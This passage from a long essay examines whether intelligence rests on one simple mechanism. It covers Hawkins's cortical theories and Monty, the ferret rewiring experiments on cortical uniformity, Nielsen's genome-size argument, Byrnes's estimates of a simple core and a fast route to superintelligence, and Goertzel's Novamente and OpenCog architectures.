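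*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports tests in which Monty had to recognise household objects and work out their orientation. It learned new objects quickly, with little computation and without losing what it had already learned, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks. This is a strength, but recognising objects is a small part of what a cortex does.

In January 2025 Numenta moved the project into an independent nonprofit led by the neuroscientist Viviane Clay, with seven other full-time employees and Hawkins as an adviser. Numenta would concentrate on improving deep learning. The project's history, *The Legend of Monty* (2025), describes experiments with robots and ultrasound. *2026 and Beyond* (2025) lists the project's goals for the following year as a larger community, a platform for other developers and more capabilities. Monty was therefore still an early research system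 more than 20 years after *On Intelligence*.

Hawkins never gave up the idea of a single repeated mechanism. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, he still described the cortex as running one algorithm over and over, but the algorithm he had in mind had changed a great deal. This is a problem for the discovery claim, because even someone convinced that the cortex repeats one mechanism may have to guess which mechanism it is.

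### Andrew Ng's change of mind

Hawkins influenced other researchers more through his book than through his software. The best-known example is Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford who later led the Google Brain project. In an interview quoted in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose: Jeff Hawkins*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Ng says that when he first joined Stanford, dreams of human-like AI put him off because he did not think they were feasible. He changed his mind when he saw evidence that "a lot of human intelligence might be due to one learning algorithm". He thought researchers might then be able to imitate the brain and make rapid progress. He said that the idea was old but that Hawkins had helped to popularise it.

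The hypothesis made a project that had seemed hopeless look manageable to Ng. He could reach this conclusion without accepting HTM, and he pursued the project with deep learning instead.

Ng later became more cautious. In his letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, he expected AGI to come from "some combination of learning algorithms", most of them probably not yet invented.

The Register reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, mentioned HTM in a 2010 talk about workable approaches to general AI. George, who left Numenta that year to start his own company, Vicarious, still thought Hawkins's book was largely right. But he preferred a more mathematical approach, while Hawkins wanted to stay close to the biology. The book's effect on AI as a whole is less clear. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion credits Hawkins with Ng's career but thinks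 deep learning would have succeeded anyway, since many people were already working on it.

### Too loose to test, or too weak to use

Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told The Register that nobody knows how the cortex works, so nobody could tell whether Hawkins was on the right track. Other academics complained that he had published few peer-reviewed papers and that his theory lacked mathematics. Hawkins answered that fifty years of neuroscience had produced plenty of data that nobody had put together. He compared the demand for more mathematics to the demand, in the early days of computing, for proofs about algorithms that engineers now use without proofs.

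A year later, Hawkins and Ahmad gave a better answer by listing six testable predictions. One is that an unexpected input should make the cells within a small group fire together, while an expected one should activate only a few of them. Another is that a neuron should rarely form more than one synapse on the same stretch of another neuron's branch. Experiments could refute either prediction, so the charge that the theory cannot be tested is too strong. The paper leaves some gaps. For instance, the cells in a group must sometimes excite and sometimes inhibit one another, but they had no specific proposal for how the cells switch.

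*Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues, 2021) shows that HTM's sequence memory can still learn, predict and replay sequences when rebuilt from more realistic model neurons. This makes the mechanism more biologically plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a memory for sequences, even if the cortex has one, is enough for general intelligence.

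The practical objection is harder to answer. In The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014), the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that Hawkins had great insights into the kinds of computation the brain must perform, but that his algorithms had been "disappointing". Hinton thought researchers should begin with methods that work, make them more like the brain, and notice when this helps.

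Hawkins replied that deep learning was "not a brain theory" and that its artificial neurons did not even approximate real ones. He thought systems built from them would never be general. He said his own software covered perhaps 5% of how humans learn, because it could sense but not act. This was a reasonable explanation for its modest results in 2014, but large neural networks have since become far more general than anything Numenta built, without the biological details that Hawkins considered essential.

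Hinton's rule also suggests a way to test those details one at a time. Hawkins and Ahmad did this when they compared HTM with a one-cell-per-column network, and they showed that the extra cells help HTM use context. An intelligent system may not need them, though, because an LSTM keeps track of context in a quite different way.

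## Does the human brain run one learning algorithm?

Hawkins could be right that the whole cortex works in the same way even if he misunderstood how it works. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that all regions of the cerebral cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs. It matters to the single-mechanism view because people depend on the cortex for vision, language, reasoning and the control of movement. If one algorithm does all of that, the human brain already contains something close to a single mechanism for general intelligence.

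### What Mountcastle proposed

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, discovered in the 1950s that the cells of the cortex form columns. In 1978 he proposed that these small circuits process information in qualitatively the same way in every region. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" and also cites his view that there is nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. If so, the visual cortex handles vision because the eyes send it signals, and its circuits could do something else if they received other signals. Mountcastle expected that working out how the circuit operates in one region would teach researchers something important about all of them.

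Hawkins claimed more than Mountcastle had. Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle wrote only of similar "processing" and that "algorithm" was Hawkins's word. Two regions could both sharpen a signal by suppressing its weaker neighbours, for example, and still learn by different rules.

Mountcastle also distinguished his idea from "equipotentiality", the psychologist Karl Lashley's older claim that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. Much of the later argument about the brain's flexibility concerns Lashley's claim rather than Mountcastle's. Regions that run the same algorithm might still be unable to take over each other's work, because each depends on its own connections to the rest of the brain.

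### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for cortical uniformity comes from experiments that Mriganka Sur's group at MIT published in April 2000. In a ferret, signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through one part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through another.

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes surgery on one-day-old ferrets. The researchers cut the auditory thalamus off from its normal input and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain region where many fibres from the eyes usually end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. They did not operate on the cortex, and they let the animals grow up before testing them.

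In an ordinary visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle. Cells tuned to the same angle sit together, and the groups for different angles meet at points called pinwheels. Sharma and colleagues imaged brain activity in four rewired ferrets and three normal ones while the animals looked at striped patterns.

The auditory cortex responded to the stripes in the rewired ferrets but not in normal ones. The rewired cortex had its own map of angles, with pinwheels. Its cells were as selective about angle as those of a normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with larger and less regular groups. The researchers also injected a tracer at single points in the cortex to see which distant cells had connections there.

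| Measure | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response of a cell to stripes, in impulses per second | 14.2 | 13.7 | No visual response |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual response |
| Patches of cells connected to one point | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the area containing those cells | 4.8 mm | 4.0 mm | 3.2 mm |

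The third row is probably the best evidence for Mountcastle's hypothesis. The researchers had changed only the incoming signals, and the long connections within the auditory cortex came to resemble those of a visual area. But the patches of connections were larger and less regular than in visual cortex, so the auditory cortex had kept some of its own organization. It also responded well to a narrower range of patterns. Wider stripes halved the response in the visual cortex of the one normal animal that saw them, and almost eliminated the response in the auditory cortex of three rewired animals.

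Sur's group also tested behaviour, because a map in the cortex does not prove that an animal sees anything. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained each ferret to go left when it saw a light on its normal side and right when it heard a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, whereas a ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone right.

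*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the control experiment. Destroying a rewired ferret's usual visual pathway made no significant difference to its performance, but destroying its rewired auditory cortex made it much worse at detecting lights, while it could still detect sounds. The ferret had therefore been using its auditory cortex to detect the lights. The ferrets could also use this cortex to tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

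This is impressive, but the main test only required an animal to notice a light, which doesn't require a map of angles. Sur was careful at the time, saying in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the visual cortex, and that the environment does not write on a blank slate.

### How far the ferret result extends

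Neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that the auditory cortex already had nearly everything it needed to process visual signals, and so did not learn a new kind of computation. In both the visual and the auditory cortex, signals from the thalamus arrive in the fourth of six layers, local circuits amplify them, and inhibitory cells suppress activity in neighbouring cells. The auditory cortex could do the same with any signals it received. Sur's group had offered much the same explanation in its paper.

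This is a strong objection to Lashley's idea but a weak one to Mountcastle's, since he had said that the two regions worked alike to begin with. A bigger problem for cortical uniformity is that the ferret experiments compared only two sensory areas, while the hypothesis covers the whole cortex. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, observed that nobody seemed to have published a successful attempt to route vision into a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and short-term memory. Nine years later, Makin and Krakauer still called the outcome of such an experiment an open question.

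Marcus and colleagues add that the surgeons relied on nerve fibres from the eyes growing into the auditory system on their own, guided partly by chemical signals that visual and auditory areas share. The prefrontal cortex may not have the same signals, so the experiment could fail there even if its circuits were suitable.

Brain injuries are a harsher test of the cortex's flexibility. If any part of the cortex could learn any job, a baby who lost one region to a stroke should recover well by using another. Makin and Krakauer report that babies who have strokes around the time of birth often recover poorly, and that most have lifelong disabilities.

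Language may not be the exception it looks like. When the right side of the brain takes over language from the left, which usually dominates, it seems to expand a job it already had. Some children with damage on the left side grow up speaking normally and use the matching areas on the right, but those areas are also active when healthy people process language. In a person born without a left temporal lobe, language activity appeared in right-hand regions that ordinary people also use for it.

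Experiments on mice show the same thing at the level of single cells. Each whisker has its own patch of cortex, and cells in neighbouring patches also respond to it weakly. After a stroke destroyed one whisker's patch, no new cells began responding to that whisker. Neighbouring cells that already responded to it came to respond more strongly, but only after researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one.

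Blind people's visual cortex also becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over it doubled their reading errors. Many scientists have taken this as proof that the visual cortex can learn to process touch. Makin and Krakauer are doubtful, because the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the brain's touch area for the reading hand, which ought to matter most. Later work found that such pulses also disrupt the processing of word meanings, so the errors may have had little to do with touch.

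Makin and Krakauer conclude that reorganisation, in the sense of a region gaining a truly new function, never happens, which goes a little too far. By their own account, the rewired ferrets had a new input and a new kind of map, but there was no proof that the animals used the map. Their review is more damaging to the popular idea that any part of the cortex can take on any function. Supporters of cortical uniformity have often relied on that idea, although Mountcastle's hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

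### How much of the brain the genes can specify

Michael Nielsen looked at the question through genetics in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He compared the information in the genes that make a human brain with the information in the finished brain:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, out of roughly 3 billion in each genome.
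2. Each base pair is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record. The whole difference therefore comes to 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain. Nielsen assigned half of it, or 125 million bits, for the sake of argument.
4. English text contains about one bit of information per letter. The brain's share is therefore equivalent to about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.
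5. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. Describing each with ten numbers would take some 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times as much.

Genes therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram of the brain. This holds even without the guess in the third step or the comparison with chimpanzees, because the entire human genome holds about 6 billion bits. Recording one bit about each connection would take 100 trillion, nearly 17,000 times as many. The genes can only set out a general plan and some rules for growth and learning, and the rest has to come from development and experience.

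Nielsen found this encouraging, since a group of people could perhaps understand 125 million bits between them. But the estimate doesn't settle whether the core of intelligence is simple. At eight bits per character and 40 characters per line, 125 million bits is enough for a program of about 390,000 lines, compared with Schmidhuber's ten. The genes have room for either a single learning rule used throughout the brain or hundreds of rules each used in one part of it.

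The figure could easily be wrong in either direction. As Nielsen recognised, much of the DNA that differs may have no effect on thought, in which case 125 million bits is far too high. But the figure also leaves out everything humans and chimpanzees share. Chimpanzees can see, remember, learn and solve problems, so most of what an engineer would need may be in the shared DNA. Nielsen guessed that the most interesting principles were in the DNA that differs, but he admitted that this was conventional human chauvinism and that he had no compelling argument for it.

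Hutter's measure of simplicity depends on the reference machine that runs the programs. Similarly, DNA produces a brain only inside a living cell, and much of that process depends on the cell's chemistry. To write the genes' plan for a brain as a computer program, an engineer would also have to supply whatever the cell contributes.

Even a short plan can be very hard to find, as Schmidhuber's estimates of search time showed. Evolution found its plan by testing living animals for hundreds of millions of years. The size of the genome is thus some evidence that a fairly compact core exists, but it is little reason to hope that people will discover that core by search.

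Nielsen thought the evidence was inconclusive. He preferred to believe in a simple algorithm because optimists try more things, and he pointed out that the motions of stars, planets and comets had looked hopelessly varied until Newton explained them all with one law. He did not expect anyone ever to write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code or fewer, but he advised researchers to act as though such a program existed. That is a sensible strategy for some researchers, but it gives no reason to think the program exists.

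### The case for many building blocks

Thirty-six years after Mountcastle's hypothesis, neuroscientists still had not agreed on what the cortex's repeated circuit was, or even on whether it existed. *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) asked whether the search for one such circuit was misguided. It proposed that the cortex contains many different building blocks, each able to carry out an elementary operation that the brain reuses for different purposes.

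They collected evidence that regions of the cortex differ in their cells, their wiring and their behaviour:

| Feature | Primary sensory areas | Motor or prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth layer | Clearly developed | Missing its usual small cells in motor cortex |
| Most common inhibitory cells | In visual cortex, those containing the protein parvalbumin (about 75%) | In prefrontal cortex, those containing the protein calretinin (about 45%) |
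| Prominent local connections | Upward, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 | Downward in motor cortex, from layer 2 to layer 5 |
| Spines, the small bumps where a cell receives signals | Fewest in primary visual cortex | Up to 23 times as many per cell in prefrontal cortex |
| Synapses in repeated use | Mostly weaken for a short time | Some in frontal cortex strengthen |
| Activity | Follows the stimulus closely | Tends to continue after the stimulus in frontal areas |

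Gene activity also varies across the cortex. One review lists 65 genes that are more active in particular regions, and neighbouring regions have more similar gene activity than distant ones.

A supporter of cortical uniformity can reply that many of these differences are settings of one algorithm. A prefrontal cell with more spines can combine more inputs, but it may learn from them by the same rule. Engineers also vary the size and learning speed of artificial networks without changing the method. This is a fair reply for cell counts and spines, and one finding that Marcus and colleagues list supports it. In the touch cortex of rodents, columns on one side have 2.5 times as many neurons as columns on the other, although they all serve whiskers, so large differences in neuron number evidently do not require different jobs.

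The reply is weaker for the direction of the wiring and the behaviour of the synapses. To keep something in mind, an animal needs activity that continues after the stimulus has gone, and synapses that strengthen with use may help to sustain that activity. A region with those synapses might therefore compute something that a sensory region cannot. But there is no agreed way to distinguish one algorithm with different settings from two algorithms, and part of the dispute is about that distinction.

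Marcus and colleagues also suggested how regions could differ in ways that a microscope would miss. Two regions might have the same layers and the same shapes of cell, yet have different chemical tags that determine which cells finally connect. In one region, a cell might connect to cells that carry a particular molecule. In the other, an identical-looking cell might strengthen its links to whichever neighbours fire at the same time. If so, the similar appearance that had impressed Mountcastle reveals little about what the circuits do. This mechanism is consistent with the evidence they cite, but they offered it as a hypothesis.

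Their provisional list of building blocks includes these:

| Operation | What it does | Likely location |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification | Recognises a thing from combinations of simple features | Visual system |
| Working memory | Keeps a pattern active after its cause has gone | Prefrontal cortex |
| Decision making | Lets one action win over the alternatives, guided by reward | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |
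| Sequencing | Puts events or movements in order | Language and motor areas |
| Variable binding | Attaches a particular item to a general role | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and other higher areas |

Variable binding, the least familiar of these, means assigning items to roles. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to make the dog the subject and the cat the object, and swap them for "the cat chased the dog". In one model, the activity of groups of neurons represents each word and each role as a long list of numbers. In this model, the brain combines the list for "subject" with the list for "dog" by a kind of multiplication, and the same connections can combine "subject" with "cat" without new learning.

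Marcus and colleagues describe three other, quite different models of variable binding. In one, the prefrontal cortex stores the addresses of other areas and uses the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, to open and close those areas. Another uses a network spanning many regions, in which sets of synapses switch on and off. In the third, neurons firing in the same rhythm link a role to its filler. Nobody knew which of these, if any, the brain used. Marcus and colleagues called their whole list a preliminary guess, and their case that the cortex varies was stronger than their case that it contains these particular parts.

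Part of their argument is now out of date. They thought uniform designs, including deep learning, had made little progress on reasoning and natural language. This was true in 2014, but language models that repeat one type of layer many times now do both very well. A repeated design can evidently support language, though this doesn't show whether the brain uses one.

Even a uniform cortex would not be the whole mechanism. The cortex works with the thalamus, which helps to route information between cortical regions, the basal ganglia, which help to choose actions, and the hippocampus, which helps to store and retrieve memories. A program that copied only the cortical algorithm might learn patterns but have no good way to choose actions or remember past events. Cortical uniformity is therefore not enough to support the sufficiency claim, that programming the core yields most of general intelligence.

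### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, still believes in something close to the single-mechanism view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. He cites the human cortex as proof that it exists. He thinks the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers.

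Byrnes also has an argument for readers who reject cortical uniformity. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the African savannah. Nobody had to breed a new kind of human to write software, and Byrnes infers that one AI design could likewise learn any job by itself, without engineers adapting it.

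People's versatility is a good argument that one system can be general, but we can't infer much from it about how many parts the system has. A brain with a hundred specialised circuits could also have been versatile enough to invent farming. The genome limits the number of parts, but Nielsen's figures show that this limit is very loose.

Byrnes concedes that the discovery has been hard. There are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are toy models. He reasons that no theory is correct and complete yet, because such a theory would lead to a program that could see, talk, plan and do science. He guessed that one would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

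### The Riemann hypothesis as a comparison

Byrnes argued that a simple core could exist even though nobody had found one, despite the money at stake. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had solved it, even with a $1 million prize on offer, but he thought it might still have an elegant proof, since many proofs look simple once somebody has found them.

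In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis that month with Claude, the company's language model. This supports the modest part of Byrnes's answer. A problem can go unsolved for 167 years despite the efforts of talented people and still have a solution within reach, so decades of failure with the cortex do not show that there is nothing to find.

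The proof does not settle whether the solution is elegant. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified a version of 17 million lines, written in a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) confirmed a version of 76,000 lines that had appeared five days after the first. The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in those five days, and it may shrink further. Computer-checked proofs also spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, so their length exaggerates the number of ideas in them.

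The length of a proof about prime numbers is not evidence about the length of the brain's learning algorithm. The two searches also differ, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove and could check any attempt, while people who study the cortex have no precise statement of what they are looking for.

The proof is harder to reconcile with another of Byrnes's claims. He expected language models to remain useful tools for researchers, comparable to a search engine or a code editor, and never to become independent researchers like people. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). That is more than a search engine does, though Byrnes could reply that a person still chose the problem and steered the work. The proof also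 does not pass his own test of general intelligence, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

### One gaming chip and 30 years of work

Because he thinks the core is simple, Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and speed could learn everything from scratch, and then run, on about one gaming graphics chip. He estimates that training it would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to build one.

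He also estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, perhaps spread over two years or less. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts his estimate with AI 2027, a scenario about the near future in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

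Byrnes bases this estimate on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early, but he expects them to struggle to get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player was the hard part, and getting it well beyond that took little extra effort. If the hard problems are already solved by the time the first brain-like system can do serious intellectual work, making it bigger and faster may be easy.

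In a long reply beneath the essay, one commenter questions nearly every step of its argument. The commenter argues that language models also have a simple core, which a guide of about 30 pages could explain, but that making them this good took many years of research, and the brain looks more complicated than that. This is a strong objection because the rest of the work could still be slow even if Byrnes is right that the core is simple.

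The commenter also expects the first version of any new method to be weak and inefficient. Developers would run it on huge clusters of chips, combine it with language models, and let it imitate people where this helped. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would probably have used far more hardware to automate large parts of AI research. The commenter gives about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

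Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and that once somebody understood the broad outline, researchers could quickly find any missing tricks in those papers. But despite this work, neuroscientists do not yet agree on what a single layer of the cortex does, and researchers would still have to work out which details mattered.

AlphaZero is not a clear precedent either. In both chess and Go, computers took many years to improve from the level of good human players to that of champions. The commenter estimated from the training records of a closely related program that going from a skilled player to one far better than any human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That would seriously delay a system that already needed a giant data centre, but one that ran on a single gaming chip would need at most 300 of them, which a small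 company could afford. The disagreement about speed therefore depends largely on how efficient the first working version would be, which nobody can measure before it exists.

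## Ben Goertzel's Novamente and the case for many mechanisms

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a simple core that somebody will find, but Marvin Minsky thought no such core existed. In a passage that Nielsen quotes in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple but very different processes, which he called agents. Drinking a cup of tea might involve one agent that grips the cup, another that keeps it level and another that registers thirst. In his account, intelligence belongs to the whole society of agents, none of which is intelligent by itself.

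Minsky later defended this view by pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them involved in different mental activities. Nielsen adds that people in all cultures have music, dance, pronouns and swear words, which suggests that evolution built some specialised behaviour into the brain. He still finds the argument unconvincing, because different structures can follow from common principles. Evolution may also have added parts for reasons that need not concern an engineer. But Nielsen ends up closer to Minsky than his liking for a simple algorithm would suggest. He approves of a remark by the mathematician Jack Schwartz that some developments in AI might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away", and concludes that AI needs many simple, powerful ideas.

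Among the early AGI researchers, Ben Goertzel made the most determined attempt to build a mind from many mechanisms. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence needs many subsystems, but his design was still a set of concepts. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes Goertzel's recollection that as a teenager he was impressed by a simple program that played checkers better than he did. He understood why some researchers had come to think that human-level intelligence was just a collection of such programs, but he thought the mechanisms should help one another.

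### Why one general method was not enough

Goertzel and Pennachin defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and measured generality relative to complexity. A system is fully general at complexity *N* if it can achieve any goal of that complexity in any environment of that complexity. People are fully general only when *N* is small. They can solve almost any reasonably simple problem, but rely on specialized mechanisms for more complex ones. Human vision, for example, copes with extremely complex scenes, but the brain cannot handle every other problem of that complexity equally well.

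Goertzel and Pennachin thought the universal learners had solved the easier part of the problem, since known methods, including Schmidhuber's OOPS, could supply general intelligence for small *N*. They thought the hard part was to support many specialised abilities and let the general methods use them. The search times for OOPS support this view, because they grow so quickly with the length of the solution.

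The argument shows that a capable mind needs specialised abilities, but not that programmers have to supply them. A good enough learner might acquire them from experience, as Voss hoped.

### A shared network instead of separate modules

Goertzel and Pennachin started Novamente in 2001, after three years on an earlier system called Webmind. They took about two thirds of the design from existing narrow AI and invented the rest.

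The easiest way to combine several programs is to run them side by side and let them exchange finished results. Goertzel and Pennachin called this loose integration and thought it could never produce AGI. In one of their examples, a user asks for profitable companies from the United States "that sell their services to schools". Grammar alone does not determine whether "their" refers to the companies or to the United States, so a separate grammar program would have to guess before passing the sentence to a program with information about companies.

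Novamente was meant to use tight integration, in which all the processes work on the same network at the same time and can change one another's settings. Knowledge about companies could then influence the grammatical analysis while it was still running. Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that such a system is harder to design, test and tune.

The network consists of nodes and links, known collectively as Atoms. A node can represent a thing, a category, a word or a small program. A link represents a relationship, for example that New York is a megalopolis, and can connect several nodes or point to another link. Each Atom carries several numbers:

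| Number | What it records |
|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the Atom is to describe the world correctly |
| Weight of evidence | How much evidence lies behind the probability |
| Importance | How much processor time the Atom should get now |
| Long-term importance | Whether to keep the Atom in memory or move it to disk |
| Recent utility | How useful work on the Atom has lately been |

The first two numbers resemble the frequency and confidence in NARS, and Wang belonged to the Novamente team for a time. Novamente can also represent an idea as a "map", a group of Atoms that tend to become active together. The map for New York, for instance, includes the city's own node and many related nodes.

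Programs called MindAgents take turns working on the network, each for a moment before the next one starts. Some of the main ones had working code when Goertzel and Pennachin wrote their chapter, and others were only planned:

| MindAgent | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First-order inference | Derives new links from existing ones | Existing |
| Importance updating | Decides which Atoms get attention | Existing |
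| Predicate learning | Evolves small programs that recognise patterns | Existing |
| Concept formation | Creates new nodes for potentially useful ideas | Existing |
| Higher-order inference | Reasons about relationships between relationships | Planned |
| Schema learning | Evolves small programs that achieve goals | Planned |
| Schema execution | Carries out those programs as sequences of actions | Planned |

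Novamente could therefore look for patterns, but the parts for learning how to act and for carrying out actions did not exist yet.

The inference agent combines probabilities by deduction, by Bayes' rule and by averaging estimates from different sources. Unlike NARS, it allows circular chains of reasoning and relies on the probabilities to settle into a roughly consistent state. This is convenient, but it risks counting the same evidence more than once.

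An Atom's importance fades by default, but it fades more slowly if work on that Atom has recently been useful, and it rises when closely related Atoms become more important. The inference agents pick Atoms at random, with probability proportional to their importance, so the system's attention shifts towards the Atoms that are proving useful.

Goertzel and Pennachin considered program learning perhaps the most difficult part of Novamente. Their method tests a population of small programs and builds new ones from the features the best ones share. They planned to use Novamente's inference rules to work out which features mattered, so that one mechanism would speed up another. Even then, the method would handle only small problems, and the system would have to assemble larger programs from small ones.

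### One task: finding patterns in gene activity

The clearest example of Novamente at work comes from biology. The task was to discover how genes influence one another, using measurements of their activity at successive moments in the life of a cell. Goertzel and Pennachin's general account of the system implies roughly these steps:

1. Conversion programs turn the measurements, along with facts from several biological databases, into nodes and links.
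2. The system sorts activity levels into categories such as "low" and "moderately high", with boundaries that it fits to the data.
3. Predicate learning combines these categories into possible patterns. It favours patterns that are short and that show up clearly and often.
4. Inference estimates whether each pattern is likely to be real, partly by comparing it with patterns in other data.

One of the patterns concerned five yeast genes. When PCL2 was low, and SIC1 and CLN3 were low or moderately low, the behaviour of the other two genes depended on the level of SWI5:

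| Level of SWI5 | Change in SWI5 | Change in ACE2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately high or high | Rises | Rises |
| Extremely high | Falls | Rises |

A method that looked only for an overall correlation between SWI5 and ACE2 would mix these two cases together and might find very little.

Another pattern drew on background knowledge by referring to all the genes associated with the regulation of a gene called CUP1. Novamente had put this category together from several databases, and nobody told the system to use it. This is a modest example of what the shared network was for, since Novamente used facts from one source to build a pattern in another.

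Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that Novamente was significantly more effective at this task than standard statistics and several common machine-learning methods, but they gave no figures in the chapter. They described their results so far as "more along the lines of data mining than ambitious AGI".

### What they wanted, and how they paid for it

Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system that could adapt over time, combine very different kinds of data, handle unforeseen situations and hold a conversation. They imagined a user asking for information about Chinese-speaking residents of African nations who send their children to school in South America. The system fails to understand, so the user repeats the request in a formal language. The system checks the meaning of one term, then provides the information. It also compares the two versions of the request, which helps it understand similar English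 sentences later.

Goertzel and his colleagues included a table comparing narrow AI with AGI. It listed narrow systems as sometimes using simple algorithms and needing little computing power, and AGI as needing complex algorithms and much more computing power. They also thought software and mathematics could not produce an AGI without experience, so Novamente would have to learn from people. It would start with a drawing program in which it and a teacher would draw shapes and talk about them. They saw no basic reason why Novamente could not eventually study and improve its own source code.

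This work was hard to fund, so the team developed Novamente mainly as a commercial project. They applied it to Biomind's genetic work and to understanding text for national security. Goertzel was still doing commercial work when Muehlhauser interviewed him in 2013, as chief scientist of the financial prediction firm Aidyia and chairman of both Biomind and Novamente LLC.

Commercial work tested the software on real problems, which Goertzel and Pennachin valued highly. But it also kept the system narrow, because engineers wrote fixed instructions for when to use each process. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that a system used this way could not come close to its maximum general intelligence, because it would not learn to control its own thinking.

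### From Novamente to OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel and Pennachin expected to finish building Novamente in one or two years. In 2008 the team instead released large parts of it as OpenCog, which anyone could use and modify. Volunteers extended it, but it was awkward to use and did not scale well. When the developers Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to a library for neural networks, OpenCog turned out to be much slower than the networks. Around 2020 several developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch, and the result was Hyperon.

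Hyperon keeps the shared network, called the Atomspace, and adds a programming language called MeTTa. Suppose the Atomspace contains the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. A one-line MeTTa program can search for the pattern "*x* is a robot" and return Sophia. The program is also stored in the Atomspace as nodes and links, so other programs can examine, reason about and rewrite it.

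Goertzel and colleagues gave language models a supporting role, helping with language and serving as one kind of long-term memory. They thought any design centred on these models would be too simple to reach human-level AGI, partly because the models lacked a well-structured working memory.

The results of this work have been modest. Goertzel and colleagues credit Novamente with research papers and "some limited practical deployments", mostly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2023 Hyperon was still under construction, and its early demonstrations had only been proposed. No published work up to late 2026 seems to demonstrate broad competence in Novamente, OpenCog or Hyperon.

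By then the most prominent claims of AGI concerned a different kind of system. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel had chaired in 2013, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The improvement supports Goertzel's view that memory matters a great deal, but it did not require a symbolic memory like the Atomspace.

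### Does combining mechanisms multiply the work?

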